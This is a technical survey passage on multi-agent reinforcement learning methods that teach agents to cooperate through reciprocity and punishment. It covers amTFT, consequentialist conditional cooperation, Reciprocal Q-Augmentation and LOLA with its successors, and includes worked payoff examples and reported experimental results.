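V₂ᶜ is the partner's value if both cooperate from now on, and V₂⁽ᵏ⁾ is its value if both play selfishly for k steps and then cooperate. The left side is therefore the partner's loss from the punishment, and the multiplier α sets how far this loss must exceed the accumulated gain. (Lerer and Peysakhovich print the inequality with its sign reversed, but only this direction makes the punishment outweigh the gain.) The agent plays the selfish policy for k steps, sets the debit to zero and returns to cooperation.

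A simple example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 4, 1 and 0, where γ = 0.9, T = 2 and α = 1.5. The partner defects in rounds 3, 7 and 10.

| Round | Partner | Debit after the round | Agent's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | defects, gains 1 | 1 | cooperate |
| 7 | defects, gains 1 | 2 | cooperate |
| 10 | defects, gains 1 | 3 | punish |

The punishment must now reduce the partner's payoff by at least 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. One round of mutual defection reduces it by only 3. Two rounds reduce it by 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, so k = 2. The agent defects in rounds 11 and 12 and cooperates again in round 13.

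The multiplier α makes the defections unprofitable in this example. The partner made its first gain eight rounds before the punishment began, and the debit doesn't grow with time. Valued at round 10, the three gains are worth about 4.46, and the partner loses about 5.13 over the two rounds of punishment, so it ends up behind. With α = 1, the agent would have stopped punishing after one round, and the partner would have lost only 2.7 and come out ahead. A partner that stopped after its second defection would have kept both gains whatever α was, since a debit of 2 doesn't exceed the threshold.

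### What the guarantee requires

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if an agent follows this kind of rule and has the exact policies and values, a sufficiently patient partner's best policy is to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. During punishment, the partner can do no better than play selfishly until the punishment ends.

Suppose the agent punishes immediately (T = 0). A partner that defects gains d now but loses at least αd from the next step on, a discounted loss of at least γαd. Any α above 1/γ therefore deters defection. A long enough punishment exists only if permanent selfish play would reduce the partner's return by more than αd, which is the usual patience condition for a permanent trigger.

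The proof relies heavily on two assumptions about the game. First, cooperative policies must be exchangeable, meaning that two players still cooperate fully when their policies come from different cooperative pairs. Second, if one player is going to play selfishly for k steps before returning to cooperation, the other can do no better during those steps than to play selfishly too. Otherwise, a player might find a way to profit from being punished.

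The punishment is not renegotiation-proof, because both players would gain by calling it off. Both lose while it lasts, as they do under win-stay lose-shift. An amTFT agent carries it out anyway because training cannot change the rule. In a designed punisher, the programmer decides in advance that the agent will punish, whether or not it has an incentive to.

### Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in the Coin Game and in a version of the Atari game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2. In Pong, selfishly trained agents tried to win every point, while agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned to hit the ball gently back and forth so that nobody scored.

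In the Coin Game, amTFT cooperated almost perfectly with copies of itself while resisting defectors. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a selfish learner against a fixed amTFT agent, and the learner came to cooperate. This second result is stronger evidence of deterrence, because a learner that explores will find a profitable deviation if an easy one exists. They have no similar result for Pong, where retraining was unstable. Unlike LOLA, the look-ahead rule from Foerster and colleagues, amTFT doesn't require knowledge of how the partner learns.

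Peysakhovich and Lerer reported the fullest Pong scores in their follow-up paper, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), which reused 18 pairs of agents from the original experiments and gave three measures. Self-match is a strategy's payoff against itself. Safety is its payoff against a defector minus a defector's payoff against another defector. Incentive is a partner's payoff from cooperating with the strategy minus the partner's payoff from defecting against it, so a positive score means the partner does better by cooperating.

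| Strategy in Pong | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

Against a defector, an unconditional cooperator loses about 24 points and an amTFT agent loses about 11. Two defectors lose about 6 each. amTFT therefore limits the damage from a defector but doesn't prevent it. It also turns a gain of 12.3 from defecting into a loss of 2.6.

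That last figure deserves some caution. In the original paper, Lerer and Peysakhovich report a safety score of −1 and an incentive score of 2.5 for amTFT in Pong, but the payoffs in their appendix give −4 and 0. An incentive score of 0 would mean that a partner lost nothing by defecting. There is good evidence that amTFT protects itself in Pong, but weaker evidence that it deters defection.

### Where the rule misfires

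In Pong, two amTFT agents lose 1.6 points each, while two unconditional cooperators lose none. The amTFT agents must therefore sometimes punish each other, even though both were built to cooperate.

Errors in the estimated gains are a likely cause. The debit is a sum, so a small bias in each step builds up. Suppose the agent overstates the partner's gain by 0.02 whenever the partner makes a harmless move other than the expected one. After 250 such moves the debit is 5, what a partner in the Coin Game would earn from five coins of the wrong colour. A threshold above 5 would prevent this false alarm, but it would also let a real defector take five coins unpunished. False alarms may also spread, because an agent punished unjustly sees its partner defecting and can add that to its own debit.

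The agent can estimate the gains with a trained value network or with rollouts, which simulate the game forward many times from the actual move and from the cooperative one. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that the networks are hard to train and that rollouts take a lot of computation. Rollouts also require a simulator of the game, which an agent dealing with a real company or person would rarely have.

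Another weakness is that the debit is measured in the partner's reward, so the agent has to know that reward both in training and in play, as Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. A seller that doesn't know its rival's costs can't calculate how much the rival gained by undercutting, and if it guesses too low, its punishment will be too short to deter.

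The problem is worse when players could cooperate in several incompatible ways, a case the exchangeability assumption rules out. Stastny and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B they get 4 and 1, if both choose S they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. Both choosing B maximises the total payoff, while both choosing S maximises the payoff of whoever gets less. If one agent is trained to maximise the total and the other to maximise the lower payoff, they will choose differently and get nothing, even though both are trying to cooperate.

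Neither agent gains from the mismatch here, so there is no gain to record as a debit. Punishment becomes relevant in their asymmetric version of the Coin Game. Some coins need both players and give the highest total reward, but one player benefits more from them. Other coins go to a single player. A principle that takes inequality into account would let the less favoured player take some of the single-player coins without retaliation. An agent that had learned to cooperate by maximising the total reward would treat taking them as defection.

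Stastny and colleagues let the agent hold a set of acceptable principles and, in effect, search for one that the partner also accepts. This increased cooperation markedly in their experiments. However, an agent willing to accept more principles is easier to exploit, and they regard this trade-off as fundamental.

### Variants of the rule

Later methods change different parts of the construction. Peysakhovich and Lerer's follow-up drops the estimate of the partner's gain. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) replaces the switch between two policies with a reward for behaving toward the partner as the partner behaves. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) keeps the switch but trains both policies without using the partner's rewards.

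| Method | What the agent learns | What the designer supplies | What it needs to know about the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | cooperative and selfish policies, values | debit, threshold, rule for punishment length | actions and rewards |
| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | cooperative and selfish policies | threshold on the agent's own reward | rewards in training, nothing in play |
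| Eccles and colleagues | one policy, a measure of how actions affect others | reward for matching the partner | observations and actions |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | cooperative and adversarial policies, a model of the partner | test, threshold, punishment length | actions |

#### Judging a partner by outcomes

An agent can't track a debit against its partner without seeing what the partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a game called Fishery around this problem. Two players stand on opposite sides of a lake and can't observe each other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature fish is worth 3, and fish mature as they swim across. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the player on the other side.

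Under consequentialist conditional cooperation, the agent looks only at its own average reward so far. Let ρ_CC be the average it would earn if both players cooperated and ρ_CD the average it would earn by cooperating with a defector. It cooperates while its actual average is above

$$(1-\beta)\,\rho_{CC} + \beta\,\rho_{CD},$$

and plays the selfish policy otherwise. The slack β, between 0 and 1, sets its leniency.

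Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if the partner always cooperates, both players' long-run average payoffs match those of mutual cooperation. They also prove that if the partner keeps the agent's long-run average payoff below the threshold, the partner earns no more than it would if both were selfish. The proof again assumes exchangeable policies, and also that long-run averages don't depend on the starting state or chance. Real games are finite, so the agent simulates a batch of games between two cooperators and another between a cooperator and a defector, and uses the results to set a threshold for each time step. In Fishery, agents built this way soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them and kept cooperating with cooperators.

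A long-run guarantee can still allow many rounds of exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma used above, ρ_CC is 4 and ρ_CD is 0, so a slack of 0.25 puts the threshold at 3. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent's average doesn't fall below 3, and the agent doesn't react, until the partner has defected 34 times in a row. With γ = 0.9, a punishment that far off will not deter the partner.

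The agent is also slow to resume cooperating. If the partner defects for the first ten rounds and then starts cooperating, the agent keeps defecting for another 11 rounds until its average has recovered. During those rounds the agent earns 5 and the partner 0, which is the penance that Farrell and Maskin proposed as a renegotiation-proof punishment. Peysakhovich and Lerer call it "giving flowers to apologize". After ten rounds of defection, a partner with γ = 0.9 would still do better to accept the penance, but after 15 the penance lasts 16 rounds and the partner would do better to keep defecting. Reducing the slack to 0.05, the value used in Fishery, cuts the 34 unpunished defections to six and lengthens the penance from 11 rounds to 25.

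In ordinary Pong, the outcome rule did as well as amTFT with far less computation, scoring 0 for self-match, −4.6 for safety and 3.3 for incentive. Peysakhovich and Lerer then made the damage random. In "risky" Pong, a player who concedes a point loses 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is still 2. In games of 1,000 steps, the outcome rule often detected a defector too late. Its safety score fell to −12.2 and its incentive score to −5.7, so a player now gained by defecting against it. amTFT scored −3.1 for safety and 2.5 for incentive, because it evaluates a move by its expected consequences instead of waiting for the actual ones. The tradeoff was a lower self-match score, −3.6 against −0.2 for the outcome rule.

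#### Matching the partner's behaviour

Both rules treat cooperation as a choice between two policies, but in many games a partner can be somewhat greedy, and an agent might want to respond with similar greed. Eccles and colleagues therefore trained "imitators" to match the behavior of selfish learners, called "innovators", while both were still learning.

An imitator first needs a measure of the innovator's conduct. It learns to predict its own future reward from the innovator's observation and action, and separately from the innovator's observation alone. The difference, n, is the "niceness" of the action: how much it raises or lowers the imitator's prospects. The niceness of a course of play is a discounted sum N of these differences, so old offences fade. The imitator never sees the innovator's rewards. To score its own conduct it applies the same network to its own observations and actions,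 which works only if the two players have the same roles and payoffs. It then receives, on top of its ordinary reward, an extra reward proportional to

$$-(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}})^2.$$

In the Coin Game, the trained network assigned an average niceness of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin, and close to zero to taking one's own coin or none. With a discount of 0.9, an innovator that takes the imitator's coin still has a score of about −0.28 two steps later. An imitator that has done nothing wrong has a score of 0 and is penalised for the gap between the two scores, which it can close by taking the innovator's coin. The imitator learns to retaliate, but its motive is a penalty that the designer added, and the environment alone would have given it no such reason to respond to a past theft.

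Imitators and innovators did better in the Coin Game than pairs of selfish learners, though neither this version nor one with a hand-coded count of thefts matched amTFT. Eccles and colleagues think this is because amTFT's sharp switch shows a learner more clearly what its defection will lead to. Their method has the advantage when amTFT is hard to apply, as in Cleanup. Players in this game must leave an apple orchard to clean a polluted river, or no apples grow. Some can clean while others eat, so there are many ways to maximise the total reward and no single cooperative policy to train. One innovator with four imitators cleaned more and collected far more apples than five selfish learners.

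Eccles and colleagues then took an innovator that had learned to clean and continued training several copies of it together, without imitators. Contributions and rewards fell quickly. The innovator had learned to cooperate with partners that reciprocate, but not how to make others reciprocate. A population that learns to cooperate from designed punishers may likewise stop cooperating if the punishers are removed.

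When the imitators had an incentive to copy the innovator's policy but not to match its niceness, the group did no better than selfish learners. An imitator that copies a policy over many episodes doesn't respond within an episode to what the innovator has just done, so the innovator faces no consequences for its actions.

#### Training both policies from one's own reward

Morri and colleagues returned to switching between two policies in a method they call Reciprocal Q-Augmentation. Their agent observes the partner's actions but not its rewards, and estimates the partner's goals by modeling itself in the partner's position.

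The agent learns a value function Q(s, own action, partner's action) from its own reward. It also learns a model that predicts how the partner will respond to each action it might take. If it is considering action a and predicts the response b, it can read off Q(s, b, a), the value it would get if the roles were reversed. For the cooperative policy, it adds a multiple of this number to its own value:

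$$Q^{C} = Q(s,a,a_2) + c\,Q(s,b,a).$$

For the other policy, it subtracts the number. That policy is adversarial, not merely selfish, because it will give up some of its own reward to lower the partner's. Swapping roles makes sense only if the players have the same actions and broadly the same incentives, but their payoffs can differ. Pairs of cooperative agents also reached the best joint outcome in a prisoner's dilemma where one player's payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the other's were 9, 7, −2 and −4.

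The switch is a cumulative-sum test, a standard way of detecting that a process has changed. At each step the agent calculates δ, the value it would expect against a partner following its own cooperative policy minus the value it gets from the partner's actual action. It then updates

$$G \leftarrow \max(0,\; G+\delta).$$

When G exceeds a set threshold, the agent plays the adversarial policy for K steps, then resets G to zero and cooperates again. A partner's good behaviour can lower G but never below zero, so the partner can't build up credit as it can under the outcome rule.

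Morri and colleagues define δ with the cooperative value Qᶜ, but the term this adds doesn't depend on what the partner actually did, so it cancels out and the test measures only the agent's own loss. An amTFT agent estimates how much the partner gained and sets the punishment to exceed it. A Reciprocal Q-Augmentation agent punishes for K steps whatever the partner gained, so whether it deters defection depends on how well the designer chose K. In Morri and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 over mutual cooperation, and a round of mutual defection lowers a player's payoff by 2. One round of prompt punishment is therefore enough if γ is at least 0.5.

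### Teaching an independent learner

Morri and colleagues tested whether the method could teach cooperation to an ordinary independent learner trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. When two PPO agents played the prisoner's dilemma, they ended up defecting against each other. Without the switch, an agent trained with the new method always followed its cooperative policy and earned 0.7 per round against a PPO agent, which earned 3.7.

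The result depended on whether the Reciprocal Q-Augmentation agent had learned its two policies beforehand and kept them fixed, or learned them while playing the PPO agent. The table shows the two players' combined payoff at the end of training, with standard deviations.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with fixed teacher | PPO with learning teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 ± 0 | 5.99 ± 0.02 | 5.99 ± 0.02 |
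| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 ± 0 | 8.00 ± 0.01 | 7.98 ± 0.04 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 ± 4 | 19.3 ± 1.7 | 16.8 ± 2.9 |

The prisoner's dilemma result is the strongest. A combined payoff of 5.99 is possible only if both players cooperate almost always, and the PPO agent could have learned to defect. Stag Hunt is a weaker test of deterrence because its players do best by hunting together and neither can gain by leaving the hunt. The teacher only has to get the learner out of a bad equilibrium. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and an equal penalty for the other, so each is tempted to undercut the other by one. The fixed teacher came close to the maximum, but the learning teacher's result overlaps with that of two PPO agents.

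Teaching a different kind of learner to cooperate is harder than cooperating with a copy. Foolproof Cooperative Learning, an earlier algorithm by Alexis Jacq and colleagues, also retaliates against deviators. According to Morri and colleagues, it mostly avoids exploitation by standard learners but brings about cooperation only among copies of itself. *Kant-Q* (2026) adds that the algorithm requires players to communicate a shared random seed for exploration beforehand.

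The teacher was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of the river-cleaning game in which a player can also zap the other out of action for five rounds. The switching agent did punish its partner, attempting about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 between two purely cooperative agents. Its PPO partner cleaned somewhat more, 189 units of dirt against 160 when two PPO agents played. Yet the combined reward was 16 ± 2, between the 14 ± 5 of two PPO agents and the 18 ± 5 that PPO reached with a partner that never switched. With only five runs per pairing, these differences are within the noise. Still, punishment might not help the punisher in this game, because a player who has been zapped can't clean the river and both players then get fewer apples.

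Morri and colleagues suggest, as future work, that an agent might learn when to switch and for how long, and so tell whether a game exposes it to exploitation or mainly requires coordination. For now the designer sets the threshold and K, even in the experiments where the agent learns everything else during play.

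## Looking one learning step ahead: LOLA and its successors

Independent learners lack an incentive to develop reciprocity. Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a learning rule that provides one. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take one ordinary gradient step, and it adjusts its own policy to do well after that step. If a LOLA agent retaliates, it has learned to do so because retaliation changes what its partner learns. The designer does not supply a switching rule, as in amTFT, or a bonus for matching the partner.

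### Deriving the update

Agent 1 expects agent 2 to change its parameters by

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where η is the learning rate that agent 1 attributes to agent 2. Later papers call it the look-ahead rate. An independent learner maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), whereas a LOLA agent maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is roughly

$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

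The step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, since agent 1's policy affects which changes pay off for agent 2. Differentiating through that dependence gives the LOLA update:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\Bigl[\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\Bigr].$$

The first term in the bracket is the independent learner's gradient. The second, the shaping term, is a product of two factors. The factor ∇θ₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy, and the mixed derivative ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would redirect agent 2's learning.

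Full differentiation produces another term, which adjusts agent 1's own gradient to agent 2's policy after its next update. Foerster and colleagues drop this term to concentrate on shaping. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) keeps both terms and calls this one "anticipate" and the shaping term "shape".

A small example shows the shaping term at work. A gift costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver. Agent 2 gives with probability c, and agent 1 gives with probability rc + (1 − r)/2. At r = 0, agent 1 gives half the time whatever agent 2 does, and at r = 1 it gives exactly as often as agent 2. The payoffs are

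$$V_1 = 3c - \Bigl[rc+\tfrac{1-r}{2}\Bigr], \qquad V_2 = 3\Bigl[rc+\tfrac{1-r}{2}\Bigr] - c.$$

Agent 1 learns r and agent 2 learns c. Agent 1's own gradient is ∂V₁/∂r = −(c − ½). Its stake in agent 2's generosity is ∂V₁/∂c = 3 − r, and the mixed derivative of V₂ is 3. LOLA therefore moves r in the direction of

$$-(c-\tfrac12) + 3\eta(3-r).$$

With c = 0.8, r = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the agent's own gradient is −0.30, because reciprocating more means giving more to a generous partner, which lowers the agent's payoff while the partner's policy stays fixed. The shaping term is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, which brings the total to +0.45. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate more, whereas an independent learner would learn to reciprocate less.

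The same result follows without calculus. If agent 1 raises r by 0.1, agent 2's reward per unit of giving rises by 0.3. With η = 0.1, agent 2's next step in c is then longer by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Each unit of c is worth 2.5 to agent 1, so agent 1 gains 0.075 and loses 0.03 through extra gifts. The gain shrinks with η, and below η = 0.04 the shaping term is too small to outweigh the loss, so r falls.

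The sign of the first term also matters for punishment. When c is below one half, agent 1's own gradient in r is positive, because matching a partner that often defects means giving away less. In this example, withholding gifts from such a partner already raises the agent's own payoff, and the agent needs the shaping term to learn to reward a partner that gives, which lowers that payoff.

### What LOLA agents learned

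Foerster and colleagues first tested pairs of LOLA agents in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma they used for independent learners, where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. Each row of the table covers 50 training runs.

| Pair | Probability of tit-for-tat play | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
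| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Independent learners, sampled play | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, sampled play | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The 20% for independent learners probably comes from agents that always defect, since they make the same choice as tit-for-tat after some outcomes. It can't mean that a fifth of the pairs cooperated through tit-for-tat, because the average payoff would then have been about −1.8. The rise from about 20% to 81% is still large, and the learned probabilities support it. In most runs, the LOLA agents cooperated at the start and after the other agent cooperated, and defected after it defected.

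In matching pennies, the players cannot cooperate. Each shows heads or tails, one wins if they match and the other wins if they don't, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Independent learners with exact gradients never reached this equilibrium and settled into nearly deterministic strategies that their opponents could exploit. Pairs of LOLA agents reached it 98.8% of the time with exact gradients and 93.2% with sampled play. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent takes into account that exploiting its opponent now will leave it more exposed after the opponent's next update.

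Mixed pairs say more about deterrence, because one side has no built-in reason to cooperate.

| Row player | Against independent learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

The entries are the row player's payoffs. A player gets a higher payoff with LOLA whichever algorithm the other player uses, so a selfish designer would choose it. The independent learner also gains from meeting a LOLA agent, though less than the LOLA agent does. In a tournament against four older algorithms, including two kinds of Q-learner, LOLA earned the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and ranked in the middle in matching pennies.

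In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. These agents had access to each other's network weights, which a real competitor would hide. In a variant with opponent modelling, each agent instead estimates its partner's policy from the partner's recent actions, by maximum likelihood, and differentiates through that estimate. The share of own-colour coins fell to about 60% in this variant, not far above the 50% expected of independent learners, which take either colour. This share also doesn't directly measure retaliation, since two agents that cooperated unconditionally would have an even higher share.

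### Two agents that each expect the other to yield

LOLA agents treat their opponent as an independent learner, and when two of them meet, both are wrong. Alistair Letcher and colleagues devised the tandem game in 2018 to show the harm. Two players choose numbers x and y, and receive

$$V_1 = -(x+y)^2+2x, \qquad V_2 = -(x+y)^2+2y.$$

Each agent does better when its own number is high and the total, x + y, is low. Independent learners settle at x + y = 1, with a combined payoff of 0. Two LOLA agents each raise their own number, predicting that the other will lower its own in response. By Hutter's formula, at η = 0.1 they settle at x + y = 1.31, with a combined payoff of −0.82. Letcher and colleagues called this behaviour arrogant. LOLA fails to preserve stable fixed points, the points that independent learners return to after a small disturbance.

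Their repair, Stable Opponent Shaping, keeps the anticipation term and multiplies the shaping term by a factor p between 0 and 1:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + p\,\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

The agent recomputes p at every step and makes it as large as two conditions allow. The shaped update must never point against the unshaped one, and shaping must fade out as the agent's own gradient approaches zero. In Hutter's implementation, once the length of that gradient falls below 0.1, p is at most the square of that length, so shaping has less than a hundredth of its full strength. Letcher and colleagues proved that the method converges to stable fixed points in a broad class of games.

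The rule still needs some shaping. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that with p = 0 it becomes an older algorithm, LookAhead, which ends in unconditional defection.

The first condition on p can also rule out costly punishment, as Hutter's version of the ultimatum game shows. A proposer divides $10 either fairly, 5 and 5, or unfairly, 8 and 2. The responder always accepts a fair split but can reject an unfair one, which costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. A responder that takes the proposer's policy as given always learns to accept unfair offers more often, since $2 is better than nothing. With a high enough η, a LOLA responder in some regions learns to accept them less often, because this pushes the proposer towards fairness. A responder using Stable Opponent Shaping never learns to do this. The first condition prevents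 its update from pointing against the unshaped one, and because the responder has only one parameter, the two updates must have the same sign. The unshaped update always makes accepting more likely, so the shaped one does too.

Restraint is also a strategic disadvantage. Hutter had LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping agents play the tandem game and found that two Stable Opponent Shaping agents earned more than two LOLA agents, but that a LOLA agent exploited a Stable Opponent Shaping agent. The choice of learning rule is then itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which each designer does better with LOLA whatever the other picks, but both would be better off if neither used it.

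In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the false assumption. One could let agent 1 assume that agent 2 is a LOLA agent, then that agent 2 assumes the same of agent 1, and so on. Foerster and colleagues had found that the first such step didn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. A second-order agent earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA agents earned. The sequence may not converge either. At the tandem game's resting point, with a look-ahead rate of 1, an independent learner doesn't move, a LOLA agent moves by 4, and agents of the next two orders move by 12 and 28.

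COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, skips the sequence and looks for a pair of update rules f₁ and f₂ that are correct about each other:

$$f_1 = \alpha\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2), \qquad f_2 = \alpha\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1+f_1,\theta_2),$$

where α is the look-ahead rate. Two neural networks represent the rules, and training reduces the gap between the two sides of each equation over many randomly drawn pairs of policies.

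This made learning more stable at high look-ahead rates, where COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached the fair split in the ultimatum game. But COLA didn't eliminate the arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that a pair of update rules can be fully consistent and still preserve none of the tandem game's stable fixed points. Two agents with accurate beliefs about each other can still push each other into an outcome that is bad for both, so the false assumption can't be the only cause of the arrogance.

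In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the algorithms compared in the paper defected at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, pairs of COLA agents came close to the best joint payoff. The paper contradicts itself about how they did this. Its introduction says that COLA doesn't find tit-for-tat, but its results section describes a noisier version of tit-for-tat. The networks also came less close to consistency in this game than in the others, so this game is a weak test of what fully consistent agents would do.

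### The same policy in different parameters

LOLA has another defect, regardless of the opponent. Its update depends on how a policy is encoded as numbers, so two encodings of the same policy can lead the agent to update in opposite directions.

The gift example shows this with one change. Suppose agent 2 learns a parameter φ, with c = 1/(1 + e^−φ), as is usual when a policy has to output a probability. At c = 0.8, a small change in φ changes c by only c(1 − c) = 0.16 times as much. That factor enters the shaping term twice, once through agent 1's stake and once through agent 2's incentive, so the term falls from 0.75 to 0.75 × 0.0256, about 0.02. The sum goes from +0.45 to −0.28, so reciprocity shrinks even though the policies, the payoffs and η are the same as before. For r to grow again, η would have to be above about 1.6.

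Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the problem by applying an invertible linear transformation to the five policy parameters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents could still represent all the same policies, but LOLA never learned tit-for-tat. When neural networks replaced the table of five probabilities, LOLA often converged to unconditional defection. The problem is worst with opponent modelling, because an agent that sees only its partner's actions has to choose its own encoding of the partner's policy, and the update depends on that choice.

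Their repair is Proximal LOLA, or POLA. The agent limits how far its behaviour changes in one update and assumes that its partner does the same. In terms of payoffs, agent 1 chooses new parameters θ₁″ to maximise

$$V_1\bigl(\pi_{\theta_1''},\,\pi_{\theta_2'(\theta_1'')}\bigr) - \beta_{\text{out}}\,D\bigl(\pi_{\theta_1}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_1''}\bigr),$$

where π is the policy that a set of parameters produces, D measures the difference between two policies, and θ₂′ solves the corresponding problem for agent 2 with its own penalty β_in. Every quantity here depends on policies alone, so Zhao and colleagues could prove that re-encoding a policy doesn't alter the result, provided the maximum is unique. LOLA turns out to be a first-order approximation to POLA that measures distance between parameters instead of policies.

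The exact problem usually cannot be solved, so the practical versions take many small gradient steps and are only approximately invariant. They also need many simulated games for each update. In 20 runs per setting, the version with exact payoffs learned tit-for-tat with both tabular and neural network policies, and it kept most of its success under the transformation that made LOLA fail.

The criterion for "found tit-for-tat" in these results is lenient. A pair qualified if it earned more than 80% of the best average reward and each agent cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other had defected. In one of the games, a player gives up 1 to contribute and each of the two players receives 0.665, so cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 0.335 and raises the other's by 0.665. To deter defection, a player that responds only to the other's last move must be at least 50 percentage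 points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, and the gap must be larger if future rewards are discounted. An agent that always cooperated after cooperation and cooperated 64% of the time after defection would meet the criterion without deterring defection. Zhao and colleagues describe the thresholds as somewhat arbitrary. They report the probabilities themselves in an appendix and say these support the same conclusion.

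### How far to look ahead

The look-ahead rate η is meant to equal the opponent's learning rate, but a designer can set it to a different value. Hutter treated it as a strategic choice. His agents play a prisoner's dilemma once per learning step, with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0. They are transparent to each other, so each can base its move on a prediction of the other's move against it, and can respond to a predicted defection instead of a remembered one. Each agent must act independently of the other with a probability of at least 0.001, which prevents an infinite regress of predictions.

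Hutter fixed the true learning rate at 1 and ran 100 pairs of LOLA agents for 1,000 steps at each of several values of η. When η was far below 1, the agents behaved like independent learners and defected. Mutual cooperation was almost certain at around η = 3. At higher values it became less reliable but remained the most likely outcome. A large η amounts to looking several of the opponent's steps ahead, and the forecast gets worse because the agent assumes the opponent will keep moving in its current direction. The pattern was similar in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory.

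The agents' policies only partly resembled tit-for-tat. Both members of a pair almost always answered predicted cooperation with cooperation. The one with the slightly lower payoff also cooperated fairly often in response to predicted defection, and the one with the higher payoff defected more often in the rare cases when it acted without a prediction. They kept probing for an advantage, and their payoffs were still fluctuating after 200 learning steps.

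A higher look-ahead rate gave no advantage in this game, but it did in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, except that the drivers get −30 each if both go straight, so answering defection with defection hurts the punisher more than giving in would.

| Look-ahead rates of the two LOLA agents | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
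|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 28.8 each | 22.5 each |
| 3 and 3 | 29.8 each | 21.2 each |
| 30 and 30 | 23.9 each | 19.7 each |
| 3 and 1 | 29.4 and 29.6 | 33.0 and 9.8 |
| 3 and 10 | 29.1 and 28.7 | 39.4 and 1.0 |

In chicken, an agent with a rate of 3 exploited opponents with both lower and higher rates, typically by committing to going straight. When both agents used the first-order formulas from the original papers with a large η, LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping agents tended to crash, each expecting the other to swerve. Willi and colleagues saw the same crashes, and found that COLA and LOLA without the first-order approximation avoided them at high look-ahead rates. Looking ahead can help sustain a threat when punishment protects the punisher, but when punishment is ruinous, it can lead both agents to make threats and neither to back down.

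### Shaping through the partner's values

LOLA requires second derivatives, and POLA adds repeated simulated updates of the opponent. Both become expensive with large networks. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid simulating the partner's learning at all. Their method, Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, assumes that the partner picks actions according to their value, with probabilities

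$$\pi_2(b\mid s) \approx \frac{\exp Q_2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q_2(s,b')}.$$

Agent 1's policy affects the partner's future rewards and therefore Q₂, so agent 1 can differentiate the partner's predicted behaviour with respect to its own policy. Each update adds the gradient of the partner's log-probability, log π₂, to the gradient of agent 1's own log-probability.

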